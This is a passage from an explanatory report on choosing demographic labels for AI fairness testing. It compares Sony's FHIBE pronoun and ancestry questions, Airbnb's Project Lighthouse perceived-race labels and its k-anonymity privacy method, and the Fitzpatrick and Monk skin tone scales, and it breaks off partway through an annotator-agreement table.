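FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries or areas. Alice Xiang, who led the project, became interested in the problem while at Partnership on AI, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). She saw researchers who wanted to test for bias resorting to the same photo collections, often gathered without proper consent. Her co-authors include Morgan Scheuerman, who led the audit of face databases described earlier.

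The FHIBE team asked for pronouns instead of gender, and for ancestry instead of race. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists the permitted answers.

| Question | Options | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | She/her/hers; he/him/his; they/them/theirs; ze/zir/zirs; none of the above; prefer not to say | Several allowed, except with either of the last two |
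| Ancestry, by region | Africa; Americas; Asia; Europe; Oceania | Required; several allowed |
| Ancestry, by subregion | **Africa:** Northern, Eastern, Middle, Southern, Western. **Americas:** Caribbean, Central, South, Northern. **Asia:** Central, Eastern, South-eastern, Southern, Western. **Europe:** Eastern, Northern, Southern, Western. **Oceania:** Australia and New Zealand, Melanesia, Micronesia, Polynesia | Optional; several allowed |

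People gave their pronouns for each photograph, since these can change, but gave their ancestry only once. Questions about disability and pregnancy were optional. People could write their own answers to some other questions, such as nationality or hair type, but the published options for pronouns and ancestry include no write-in box. Sony recorded the written answers as "Not listed" and withheld the text for privacy.

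Samira, the Belgian whose parents grew up in Morocco, could tick Northern Africa, Western Europe or both. That is better than having to choose between White and Black. But she could not write "Amazigh", and she would share the Northern Africa label with people of Egyptian and Sudanese descent.

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that because the images and labels would be public, they wanted to reveal as little sensitive information as possible while still allowing useful tests. People are more likely to share their pronouns openly than their gender identity or sex. Recording pronouns instead protects a trans woman who uses "she", but it also means that nobody can use the labels to test how well a system works for trans women. It protects Robin much less, because "they/them" beside a photograph reveals almost as much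 to a hostile viewer as "non-binary" would.

### Who controlled the answers at Sony

Sony wrote the list of values that each answer could take. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, describe the document that gave this list to the vendors, the companies that recruited and paid participants. Vendors had some influence over the instructions. When they found the labels for head position and for interactions between people ambiguous, Sony added examples at their request. Sony also held weekly question sessions with them. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) credits conversations with Sony's business units and other companies with making the project more ambitious.

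None of these accounts describes participants or community groups helping to choose the pronoun or ancestry options. Lawyers, Sony's AI ethics office and an independent ethics board reviewed the project, but reviewing a study's risks does not make the reviewers representatives of its participants.

FHIBE kept participants' own labels even when a quality checker disagreed. For visible traits such as hair type, the checker could add a second label, and Sony published both. Checkers could not change anyone's pronouns or ancestry. MORPH, by contrast, settled some people's race by inspecting their photographs.

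Participants lost control over their labels when Sony counted the answers. Suppose Samira ticks "Africa" and declines to name a subregion. Sony's analysis then counts her in all five African subregions, including Southern and Middle Africa, where she has no known family. The team wanted to use incomplete answers, but this method assigns people to subregions they didn't choose. It would have been more accurate to count her only in the results for Africa as a whole.

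Sony's main results tables also reduce pronouns to two columns, "she" and "he". They give no pronoun result for anyone who chose only "they/them", probably because too few people chose the other options to give reliable figures. Sony also wanted a diverse group of annotators, and when counting them it treated anyone who chose neither "she" nor "he" as half of each.

### Refusing to answer and withdrawing later

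People could decline to state their pronouns, their subregion, or whether they were disabled or pregnant, but everyone who took part had to give at least one region of ancestry. Sony published disability, pregnancy, height, weight and country of residence only as overall figures.

Consent to FHIBE is revocable. A participant can ask Sony to remove some or all of their data for as long as the dataset is available, and keeps the payment. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain the procedure:

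1. The participant writes to Sony by email or through the FHIBE website.
2. Sony checks the person's identity and confirms the request. It has arranged to deal with requests within 30 days.
3. Sony publishes a new version without the withdrawn images and labels.
4. Sony emails everyone who downloaded the old version and instructs them to delete it.

Sony lets every participant withdraw their images, including participants in countries whose laws would not require it. Where possible, it replaces a withdrawn image with one of someone with similar pronouns, age and regional ancestry, to keep FHIBE about the same size and equally varied.

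Most dataset creators cannot offer this, because they do not know who has copies. Sony knows, because users must register with an email address. But it relies on them to delete their copies, and it says it will not track how they use the data. Withdrawal also cannot undo research or software already produced with the images. The consent form told participants this, and warned that someone might use their photographs for deepfakes or catfishing (pretending to be them online).

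### When somebody else may have filled in the form

A self-identified label can be trusted only if there is good evidence that the person in the picture supplied it. Sony let people send in old photographs, which gave FHIBE more varied scenes but made impersonation easier. The team removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because it suspected that the person who submitted them was not the person shown. That is a very large number of removals for a dataset that ended up with 1,981 people. Some will have been false alarms, because the team removed all of a person's pictures if one turned up online, and people do post photographs of themselves.

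Xiang and colleagues then searched by hand for a random 400 of the 2,017 people who remained, found 14 of them online and removed them. From this they estimated that about 3.5% of the 2,017 were suspicious. If impostors made some of the remaining submissions, they chose the "self-reported" pronouns and ancestry for the people pictured, so those labels are perceived labels.

The team suspects its own efforts to be fair encouraged some of the fraud. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and minimum-wage rules gave people a reason to claim they lived somewhere richer. The removed images more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Removing these images left FHIBE with fewer people from groups that were already scarce.

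### What the labels revealed about models

Porgali and colleagues describe Meta's dataset without testing models on it, so the results here come from FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, including face detection and face verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person). They set each verification model to accept a wrong match only once in 1,000 attempts, then measured how often it recognised a true match.

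| Face verification model | True matches accepted, "she" | True matches accepted, "he" |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 60% | 82% |
| ArcFace | 87% | 98% |
| CurricularFace | 97% | 99% |

FaceNet would fail to match someone who uses "she" to her own photograph 40% of the time, compared with 18% for someone who uses "he". The team traced the gap to hairstyles, which changed more between pictures of people who use "she". A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hairstyles instead of collecting many more photographs of women.

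Differences between ancestry groups varied by model. The face detector MTCNN had an average recall of 64% for people with African ancestry and 71% for people with Asian ancestry. RetinaFace, another detector, scored 80% for both. Figures for people with ancestry in Oceania are much less certain because the verification test included only 11 of them.

The labels also exposed stereotypes in two general-purpose models. The team gave CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, both gendered descriptions and neutral ones such as "a photo of a person". It matched 69% of people who use "he" to a neutral description, but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". When the team asked it about a person's crimes or convictions, it gave toxic answers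 more often for people with African or Asian ancestry.

The most important finding for choosing categories is that Xiang and colleagues saw much larger gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. Part of this may be chance, because smaller groups produce more extreme results, although the team excluded groups of fewer than ten people and checked for statistical significance.

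RetinaFace's performance was among its worst for people who use "he" and have light skin and African ancestry. MTCNN's was among its best for people with the same skin type and regional ancestry who use "she". A test based on skin tone alone would have grouped all of these people with light-skinned Europeans. Hazirbas and colleagues expected skin tone, location and language to serve most of the purposes of a race label, and these results are a reason to doubt that they can.

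### Regional ancestry instead of race

Xiang and colleagues give two main reasons for asking about ancestry. Countries have no common list of races, and some, such as France, strictly limit the collection of racial data. Regions are easier to define. "Black" can mean different people in Australia and the United States, as Mickel pointed out, while "Western Africa" means much the same in both. People in Nairobi and Lima can answer the same question, and a tester can put their answers in one table. People with mixed backgrounds can tick several boxes, which many older lists did not allow.

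The crowdwork sheet adds another reason, which is that Sony avoided labelling socially constructed concepts such as race and ethnicity. This reason is weaker because Xiang and colleagues themselves describe pronouns and ancestry as social constructs. They also admit that some people do not know their family history, that ancestry may not match appearance, and that scientists define ancestry in different ways.

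The ancestry regions on Sony's form do not show how a society treats people, because racism does not follow regional borders. An Aboriginal Australian and a white Australian could both tick "Australia and New Zealand". Roma people in Romania could tick "Eastern Europe", as could the neighbours who discriminate against them. Dalits, who face caste discrimination in India, would share "Southern Asia" with everyone else there. Black Americans might tick "Western Africa", "Northern America" or both, depending on how far back they think the question goes.

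Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 people who tick only "Northern America", of whom 800 are white and 200 are Black. It misses 2% of the white people (16 faces) and 12% of the Black people (24 faces). The overall miss rate for Northern America is 4%, which looks unremarkable. FHIBE allows results to be split by skin tone as well, which would reveal much of this gap. Skin tone would not reveal a gap caused by hairstyles, names or speech that people associate with Black Americans of any skin tone. It would also not reveal gaps affecting Roma people or Dalits, whom skin tone does not reliably distinguish from their neighbours.

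A direct question about race would capture more of this within one country, provided the list suited that country. Even then, self-identified race may differ from what an employer or police officer perceives. Ancestry seems the better choice for a benchmark of cameras and image models across 81 countries, but it would be a poor choice for testing a hiring system in Chicago. Sony's terms prohibit some of the most worrying uses, including testing law enforcement tools and certain high-risk systems in work, education and immigration. The risk is that other developers could copy FHIBE's ancestry question into those areas because a respected dataset had used it.

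Developers could also ask about regional ancestry everywhere and add a local race or ethnicity question where the law allows it. A tester could then use the ancestry question to compare countries and the local question to look for local discrimination. Adding the local question would cost more, and developers would be asking people to reveal more, so people likely to face that discrimination should have a say in whether it is worth it.

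### Should experts set the list?

Speed is one argument for leaving categories to experts. Meta published its design in November 2022 and the finished dataset four months later. Consulting communities in seven countries would probably have taken longer, and the groups might have disagreed.

A stronger argument is that a fairness test needs the same labels for many people, and every extra option makes the groups smaller. Combining FHIBE's age groups, pronouns, ancestry subregions and skin tones already produces 1,234 groups, half of them with nine images or fewer. If people in each country had written their own list of categories, testers could have compared very little between countries.

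Experts may also know about risks that participants do not. Sony's lawyers had to design consent forms for dozens of countries, and the company did not recruit residents of mainland China or of four US states, including California and Texas. A community group might propose a question that would be unlawful to ask in some places where the project recruits.

These reasons support involving experts, but not letting them decide alone. A lawyer can reject an unlawful question without writing all the others. A statistician can explain that a group of nine people is too small for a separate result, then let its members decide whether to merge with another group or go without one.

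Fairness specialists at Meta and Sony made different decisions about gender identity, which shows that expertise does not settle the matter. Both teams reviewed the literature and cared about privacy. Meta's team decided to ask whether people were transgender and to publish the answers alongside videos of their faces and voices, which allows tests of how well systems work for trans people. Sony's team decided that gender identity was too sensitive to collect for a public dataset, which protects trans people from exposure. Choosing between these benefits is a judgement about risk, and neither team reports asking trans people, although they would bear most of the consequences of a mistake.

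A few paid discussion groups about the pronoun and ancestry questions would probably have added little to the cost of FHIBE. Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, besides the work of 25 staff over two to three years. Sony could also consult the participants now, since it needs to stay in contact with them to handle withdrawals. They would be an imperfect panel, because the project's materials were all in English and everyone had to pass a short English test, but they know what it was like to answer the questions.

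A participant who dislikes the categories can withdraw but cannot change them. If Samira withdrew because the form had no place for "Amazigh", Sony would delete her pictures and, where possible, replace her with someone of similar age who uses the same pronouns and ticked "Africa". The list of categories would stay the same, and developers using the updated dataset would not know why she had left.

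## Airbnb's Project Lighthouse: civil rights groups advise on perceived race labels

Airbnb, the home-rental company, launched Project Lighthouse in the United States in 2020 to find out whether hosts turn guests away because of the race they infer from a name or photograph. The project therefore uses perceived race labels, whereas Meta and Sony asked people to describe themselves. Airbnb developed the project with Color Of Change, an online racial justice organisation with millions of members, and with advice from several other civil rights and privacy groups.

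### Why Airbnb needed labels

*Your ability to successfully book an Airbnb has a lot to do* (Bove, 2022) describes a 2015 Harvard experiment in which researchers sent about 6,400 booking requests from fake accounts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than guests with identical profiles but distinctively white names. Black travellers also used the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to share their experiences of being refused. In 2016 Airbnb agreed to a civil rights audit, led by Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official.

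Airbnb then made several changes. The best known came in 2018, when it stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they had accepted the booking. But Airbnb does not ask users their race, so it struggled to measure whether the changes were working, according to the Harvard Kennedy School case study *Project Lighthouse*.

### From a profile to a label

Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, set out the method. All of them worked on Airbnb's anti-discrimination team. Combined with the company's notices to users, their account gives this procedure:

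1. Airbnb tells US hosts and guests about the project and lets them opt out.
2. It selects profiles at random and counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
3. Software blurs those counts so that several guests share the same numbers. It also replaces each account number with a random one, and Airbnb does not keep the list that connects the two.
4. Airbnb sends the first names, photographs and random numbers to an outside research partner, in an encrypted file that only the partner can open.
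5. A worker at the partner looks at each name and photograph and picks one race label from a permitted list.
6. The partner returns the labels and random numbers. Airbnb joins them to the blurred counts, alters a few labels for privacy and deletes the random numbers.
7. Analysts compare the groups, and Airbnb deletes the data after 30 days.

The workers must be based in the United States, and the partner may not tell them that the client is Airbnb. They may not use software to choose a label. Basu and colleagues thought software that infers race from faces needed more scrutiny, including from their civil rights and privacy partners. They had also tested estimating race from surnames and addresses, and found it too inaccurate.

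The resulting label may differ from the race the host perceived, because the partner's workers see the guest's photograph and hosts now decide without it. For example, a worker would probably label a Black guest named Emily as Black, while a host who sees her name but not her photograph may assume she is white. Including guests like her probably makes the gap look smaller than it would if the labels recorded what hosts inferred. Labels based on photographs do help Airbnb find problems that don't depend on the host's guess, such as Black guests having fewer reviews.

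Guests have little control over this. Airbnb (2020) told users by email that it might use the name and photograph of anyone who had not opted out by 31 August, although people could still opt out later. Fewer than 1% of US hosts and guests had opted out by the end of 2022. Requiring people to opt in would have produced a smaller and perhaps less typical sample. But many people ignore company emails, so the low figure is weak evidence that users agreed. Partnership on AI also asks for opt-in consent in its guidelines.

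Guests also can't find out which label they received. Letting them correct it would defeat the purpose of a perceived label, but they can't challenge the list of labels either.

### How the privacy method works

A table with race labels beside booking histories could reveal a guest's label even without names. An employee who knew that only one guest had 40 accepted requests and nine rejections could find that guest's row and read the label. Airbnb protects against this with *p*-sensitive *k*-anonymity. The table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of booking counts appears in at least *k* rows. It is *p*-sensitive if each set of matching rows contains at least *p* different race labels.

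This invented example uses *k* = 3 and *p* = 2. The names are only there to help the reader, and the stored table has none.

| Guest | Real counts (accepted, rejected) | Stored counts | Partner's label | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | White | White |
| Ben | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | White | Black |
| Carl | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | White | White |
| Dina | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | Black | Black |
| Eve | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | White | White |
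| Feng | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | Asian | Asian |
| Gus | 40, 9 | Removed | None | None |

Every guest starts with unique counts. The software replaces Ana's, Ben's and Carl's counts with their average, so nobody can tell which of the three rows is Ana's. But the partner labelled all three White, so an employee who knew that Ana was one of them would still learn her label. The software therefore changes one label at random, in this case Ben's. The second set already has three different labels, so the software doesn't change any of them. It removes Gus because averaging his counts with anyone else's would distort them too much.

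Airbnb uses a *k* of at least 5 and a *p* of 2. Basu and colleagues chose the minimum of 5 after reviewing the thresholds that other institutions, such as state health departments, use when they publish figures on small groups. To test the effect on accuracy, they simulated experiments with 400,000 booking requests in which a change to the site narrowed the gap by one percentage point. On average, the method understated the improvement by 3.4% when *k* was 5 and 11.3% when it was 100.

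The method stops an Airbnb employee from knowing for certain which label a guest received, but the employee may still be able to make a good guess. If four of five matching rows have the label Black, the employee can be fairly confident about any one of the five guests. It also doesn't protect people from the research partner, whose staff see names and faces. A dishonest worker there could match the photographs to public ones and learn who had received which label. Basu and colleagues rate the likelihood of this as high, and were studying ways to disguise the faces.

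The method also causes problems for small racial groups, because *k* sets a minimum number of guests who share a booking history but no minimum size for a racial group. Suppose the data cover 100,000 guests, and 500 of them fall into 100 sets of five in which everyone is labelled White. The software changes one label in each set. If it spreads these 100 changes evenly over four other labels, each gains 25 guests. That hardly matters to a group of 10,000, but in a group of 200, the 25 relabelled guests would make up 11% of the new total. Because they have white guests' booking histories, they would make any gap between that group and white guests look smaller.

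Airbnb could therefore add a label such as "Native American" and still get a poor measurement. A larger sample would help. Splitting the results by region would make the measurement worse, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge, because fewer guests would share the same details and the software would have to blur or remove more of the data.

### What the outside groups influenced

The groups helped bring the project about and shape its purpose. Rashad Robinson, then president of Color Of Change, said his organisation "negotiated" Project Lighthouse. In a notice to hosts, Airbnb credited Color Of Change and Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, with helping with research into when and where discrimination happens. Murphy, who became a paid adviser to the company after the audit, wrote that working with these and other groups ensured Airbnb collected only data appropriate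 to fighting discrimination.

Their influence on privacy is easier to trace. Airbnb credits the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, with advising on ways to protect users. Staff from the center, Upturn and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reviewed the technical paper. Basu and colleagues write that Gennie Gebhart of the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that guests with unusual first names were easier to identify from their photographs, which led the team to expand its research on that risk. They also write that Cathy O'Neil and Jacob Appel, of an algorithm-auditing firm, worked out an attack on a related version of the privacy method. The paper does not name Color Of Change among its reviewers.

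The public record does not show who chose the race categories. Basu and colleagues require only that each label be listed in the partner's current contract. Their paper focuses on the gap between Black and white guests. Airbnb (2022) used five groups in its first published results: Asian, Black, Latino/Hispanic, White and Other/Unknown. It thanked eight organisations for their guidance on the project but did not report whether any had proposed, debated or approved this list.

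The groups that have labels are similar to the groups the advisers represent. Color Of Change, the NAACP and the National Action Network campaign mainly for Black Americans, Asian Americans Advancing Justice for Asian Americans, and the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC) for Latinos. None of the eight advisers works specifically for Arab Americans or Native Americans, and neither group has a label. This may be a coincidence, since many American datasets use similar labels. The eight also include the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a broad coalition through which other groups may have had some say.

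The choice limits what Airbnb can find, whoever made it. For example, one worker might label a guest named Samira, whose parents grew up in Morocco, as Latino/Hispanic, while another might label her White or Other/Unknown. If hosts often refused guests with Arabic names, those refusals would be spread across several groups and might not show up in any of them. The partner also gives each guest only one label. A Black Dominican guest named José would count as either Black or Latino, although a host might discriminate against him for being both.

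### What the labels showed

Airbnb's main measure is the booking success rate, the share of attempts to reserve a place that end in a confirmed booking. The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 attempts. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) added figures for 2023.

| Perceived group | 2021 | 2023 | Gap from White, 2021 | Gap from White, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% | n/a | n/a |
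| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Other/Unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

(In its 2022 summary, Airbnb gave the Latino/Hispanic rate as 94.4%, but its full report and the 2024 update both have 93.4%.)

The gap between Black and white guests' booking failure rates nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, but Black guests' relative disadvantage shrank much less. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of white guests' attempts, so a Black guest's attempt was 46% more likely to fail. In 2023, the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, so a Black guest's attempt was still 37% more likely to fail.

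The overall rate also does not show how often hosts refuse people, because about three in five attempts in 2021 used Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without asking the host. If all Instant Book attempts succeeded and they made up 60% of attempts in both groups, all the failures would be among the other 40%, which were requests to hosts. About 22% of Black guests' requests would then have failed, compared with 15% of white guests'. The rate also excludes anyone who expected a refusal and never tried to book.

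Project Lighthouse helped Airbnb decide what to change. Its analysts found that hiding photographs had closed only about a fifth of the gap between Black and white guests. They also found that guests labelled Black or Latino/Hispanic had fewer reviews, partly because more of them were new to the site. Many hosts allowed Instant Book only for guests with at least one review and no bad ones, which excluded newcomers. From November 2022, hosts could instead allow it for guests with a "good track record", which did not require a review. Airbnb estimated that this would let at least five million more people use Instant Book. The company also made it easier for people who travel together to share a review, and made unanswered requests more prominent for hosts.

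These changes apply to everyone because Airbnb cannot tell from the data which individual guests to help. They probably contributed to the improvement, and Airbnb partly credits them for it. But success rates rose for every group between 2021 and 2023, and comparing two years cannot separate the effect of these changes from everything else that happened in between.

The 2023 figures are the latest. Airbnb's page on the project, *2024 update* (2024), listed no newer report in September 2026. Accusations of discrimination have continued. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a Black woman from Georgia sued Airbnb and a property owner in July 2026, alleging that she had been refused because of her race. One lawsuit can't show whether the gap has changed since 2023.

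### Advice does not control how Airbnb uses the tool

A year after the launch, Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team* (2021) reported on a gap that Airbnb had missed. Smart Pricing, an algorithm that sets a host's nightly rate, came out in 2015. A company spokesperson said one of its aims was to reduce the difference in earnings between Black and white hosts. University researchers found that it reduced the gap by 71% among hosts who used it, but Black hosts were 41% less likely to use it. Across all hosts, the daily earnings gap grew from $19.80 to $23.70.

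The researchers inferred hosts' race from photographs with their own software. Airbnb already had a tool for studying such questions but had not used it to check Smart Pricing. Its anti-discrimination team had five full-time members, while the company's product teams usually had 10 to 15. None of the five was Black, and one told Tech Brew that the team had no time to look for problems proactively.

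O'Neil, who had helped design Project Lighthouse, seemed surprised that outsiders had found the problem first. Aaron Rieke of Upturn said it was exactly the kind of problem the project should catch, and suggested that Airbnb might need to change its priorities or spend more. They could criticise Airbnb in public but could not order an analysis or hire anyone to do it. On the scale from "consult" to "empower", the organisations seem to have reached "involve" on privacy, and Color Of Change may have reached "collaborate" on the project's purpose. Airbnb kept control of what to measure and when to publish.

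### Can an organisation speak for a group?

Asking individual guests instead would probably have worked badly for the privacy method, because few travellers could find a flaw in *p*-sensitive *k*-anonymity. Established organisations can also stay involved for years, long after most volunteers would have lost interest. Airbnb's civil rights roundtable began meeting in 2016 and was still meeting in 2022.

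Organisations also have bargaining power that a guest complaining alone lacks. When Airbnb announced its first reforms, MPR News' *Airbnb unveils changes to address racial discrimination* (2016) quoted Robinson as saying they showed that organised Black communities could hold very large companies to account. According to his account in Black Enterprise's *Color Of Change Responds To Airbnb’s Project Lighthouse Report*, Color Of Change raised concerns in July 2022 about people renting out former plantations, and after months of talks Airbnb banned listings of former slave houses.

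But an organisation can be a good negotiator without being representative. Color Of Change's members joined to campaign against racism, and most Black Airbnb guests are presumably not among them. A Nigerian student and a Black American retiree may have different experiences with hosts. José might want Color Of Change and LULAC to agree on how to count him, but asking both organisations would help only if someone raised his case.

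Organisations also have interests of their own, and a group that has announced a victory, or that has other projects with the company, has some reason not to complain about a missing category. Color Of Change used the 2022 results to ask supporters for donations in *With your support, we can make our Airbnb win a standard*. Airbnb had announced a donation to the NAACP shortly before it launched the project, and had earlier worked with the NAACP and LULAC to recruit hosts. Leaders of the NAACP and Color Of Change praised the 2022 report. Their praise may well have been sincere, since Airbnb had published unflattering figures that most companies would keep private.

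It would be sensible to use both. Airbnb met guests who had reported discrimination during the 2016 audit, and it says it repeatedly asked hosts for feedback while developing Project Lighthouse, but it describes no discussion with guests about the labels. A panel of guests who believed hosts had refused them because of their race could have told Airbnb what they thought the hosts had noticed. If several had mentioned an Arabic name or a headscarf, Airbnb would have had a reason to add a label, and the privacy experts could have worked out how large a sample the new label would need.

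## Skin tone scales: asking people which one represents them

Airbnb took advice from organisations that speak for affected groups. Google directly asked people in the United States how well different skin tone scales represented them. Annotators use these scales, which run from light to dark, to label faces in photographs.

### A sunburn scale applied to photographs

In 1975 Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, devised the scale that later became standard in AI. He wanted to predict how patients' skin would react to treatment with ultraviolet light. His four original types, intended for white patients, described how easily a person burns and tans. In 1986 he added Type V for brown skin and Type VI for black skin, according to *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*.

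Doctors find a patient's Fitzpatrick skin type by asking about past sunburns and looking at the skin, hair and eyes. Annotators with only a photograph cannot do this, so computer vision teams have asked them to rate skin colour on a six-step scale and have called the result a Fitzpatrick type. Arun Vemury, of the US Department of Homeland Security, objected to this practice in 2020, pointing out that the original scale is a survey about sensitivity to sunlight and that medical researchers had found it an unreliable guide to skin colour.

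The scale also divides light skin more finely than dark skin. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, cite a study in which the standard definitions fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group. Broad categories at the dark end can hide high error rates. Suppose Type VI covers three visibly different shades, and a face detector misses 2% of faces in the lightest, 4% in the next and 15% in the darkest. With equal numbers of each, a tester would record a 7% miss rate for Type VI and not learn that the rate for the darkest shade was more than twice as high.

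Use of the scale in computer vision grew after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers varied with skin type. They had a dermatologist assign the types. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling process in detail, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported how many people of each tone the dataset contained.

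### How Ellis Monk made a ten-step scale

Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, studies how skin tone affects inequality, including among people of the same race. He had spent a decade surveying people about how skin tone had affected their lives, according to Google's *A closer look at the research*. His skin tone scale dates from 2019, according to the Harvard Department of Sociology's *Ellis Monk's research highlighted in The Harvard Gazette* (2026).

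Black Enterprise reports that Monk produced the shades with Photoshop and other digital art tools, and wanted them to cover the variety of skin tones within and across racial groups in the Americas. It is less clear how he settled on these ten colours. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) describe the method as not publicly known, although Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, refer to a paper of his on the scale's development.

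Google and Monk tested the scale for about a year, and Google released it in May 2022. Annotators normally use a version of it with a row of shaded spheres, which show how each tone looks in light and shadow, while researchers who need exact colour values use flat swatches.

Other developers quickly adopted Monk's scale. Meta used both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales in Casual Conversations v2, then only Monk's in *FACET* (2023), a set of labelled photographs. FACET's creators considered Fitzpatrick types unreliable for annotating images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two AI image generators, also favours Monk's scale as better at covering the range of human skin tones.

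### The survey of 2,214 people

*Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (2024), by Monk, Eyee, Courtney Heldreth of Google and other colleagues, reports a survey of 2,214 people in the United States. The survey compared Fitzpatrick's six types, Monk's ten shades and the 40 shades of Fenty Beauty, Rihanna's make-up brand. The main question was whether people felt that a scale represented their own skin tone.

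Respondents, especially people with darker skin, people of colour and women, considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than Monk's ten shades or Fenty's 40. Monk and Eyee found no statistically meaningful difference between the Monk and Fenty scales.

A survey of this size can detect fairly small differences, so the first result may reflect only a small advantage for Monk's scale over Fitzpatrick's. The second result gives no sign that people missed Fenty's extra 30 shades, but it doesn't prove that Monk's and Fenty's scales are equally good, particularly for small groups of respondents. Monk was also testing his own scale, with staff from a company that was about to use it in its products.

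The way a survey displays the scales can change the answer too. Cook and colleagues designed a ten-step alternative to Monk's scale and asked 1,747 volunteers which of the two better matched their skin. When the scales appeared on a grey background, volunteers of every race preferred the new scale. On a white background, Black volunteers still preferred it, but Asian, Hispanic and white volunteers preferred Monk's. The team thinks this may be because pale swatches are easier to tell apart on white. A survey therefore needs to test more than one background before anyone treats its result as what a community wants.

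Google's survey asked people to rate finished scales. Respondents had no part in choosing Monk's ten shades and were not asked to design an alternative. The survey therefore counts as "consult", the lowest of the four degrees of participation. Poor ratings could still have persuaded Google to change or drop the scale, and Google said it would take the scale to more countries and use what it learned in future versions. Samira, who is Belgian, would not have been eligible for the US survey, but a developer anywhere can use the scale to label her photograph.

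People would have had more influence if researchers had involved them earlier. For example, a team could ask several hundred people to match their own skin to a palette of a hundred colours, then choose the scale's ten shades so that as few people as possible were far from the nearest one. The participants' answers would then determine the shades, though they still wouldn't control how developers used the scale.

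### Why 40 shades may be worse than ten

Google's researchers thought that rating images reliably on a 40-point scale would be almost impossible. Annotators have to label thousands of photographs of strangers, taken in varied lighting, whereas someone buying foundation has only one face to match and can try the product on it.

Neighbouring shades can be hard to tell apart. Colour scientists express the difference between two colours as a distance, ΔE. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated colours less than 2 apart as indistinguishable. On the Von Luschan scale, a 36-step chart from the 1890s, ten categories failed this test. Neighbouring shades on Monk's scale were 11.3 apart on average, but its two lightest were only 3.0 apart.

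Lighting also makes fine distinctions harder. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on Monk's scale. On a scale with 40 evenly spaced shades covering the same range, that shift would be more than four steps.

Finer scales, like longer lists of categories, also leave fewer people in each group. A tester could merge neighbouring steps, but the annotators would then have spent time on distinctions that nobody used. If the scale has too few steps, a tester would have to label the photographs again to split Type VI into three shades.

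A ten-step scale is a compromise between these problems, and there is no strong evidence that it is better than one with, say, eight or twelve steps. When reviewers asked Schumann and colleagues how the number of steps mattered, the team called the question interesting but outside the scope of its study. Barrett and colleagues varied the scale in an experiment with 165 people and found no significant effect on agreement. The order of the steps and the type of image, such as whether it included a face, did have an effect.

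*Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), which Alice Xiang of the FHIBE team co-wrote, proposes measuring skin colour from red to yellow as well as from light to dark. Two groups can have the same average lightness but differ in hue, and a scale that runs only from light to dark cannot record that difference, however many steps it has.

### Testing annotators in five countries

Schumann and colleagues tested whether annotators could use Monk's scale consistently. They photographed 19 people whose skin tones covered all ten steps, taking all of each person's pictures within four hours so that no one's tan could change. Their dataset, MST-E, has 1,515 images with varied poses, expressions and lighting. One author suggested labels, and Monk made the final decision. He also picked the image of each person that best represented their skin tone, and the team paired it with one taken in worse light.

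The team then paid annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines to label the images. Five people in each country rated each image, giving 25 labels per image, apart from a few that annotators skipped as too difficult.

The team measured agreement between annotators with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than from disagreement between annotators. It equals 1 if all annotators give each person the same rating, and is near 0 if the ratings don't depend on who is pictured.

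| Images rated | Country with lowest agreement | Country with highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All images of each person | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Best image of each person | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Matching image in worse light | 0.82 | 0.95 |

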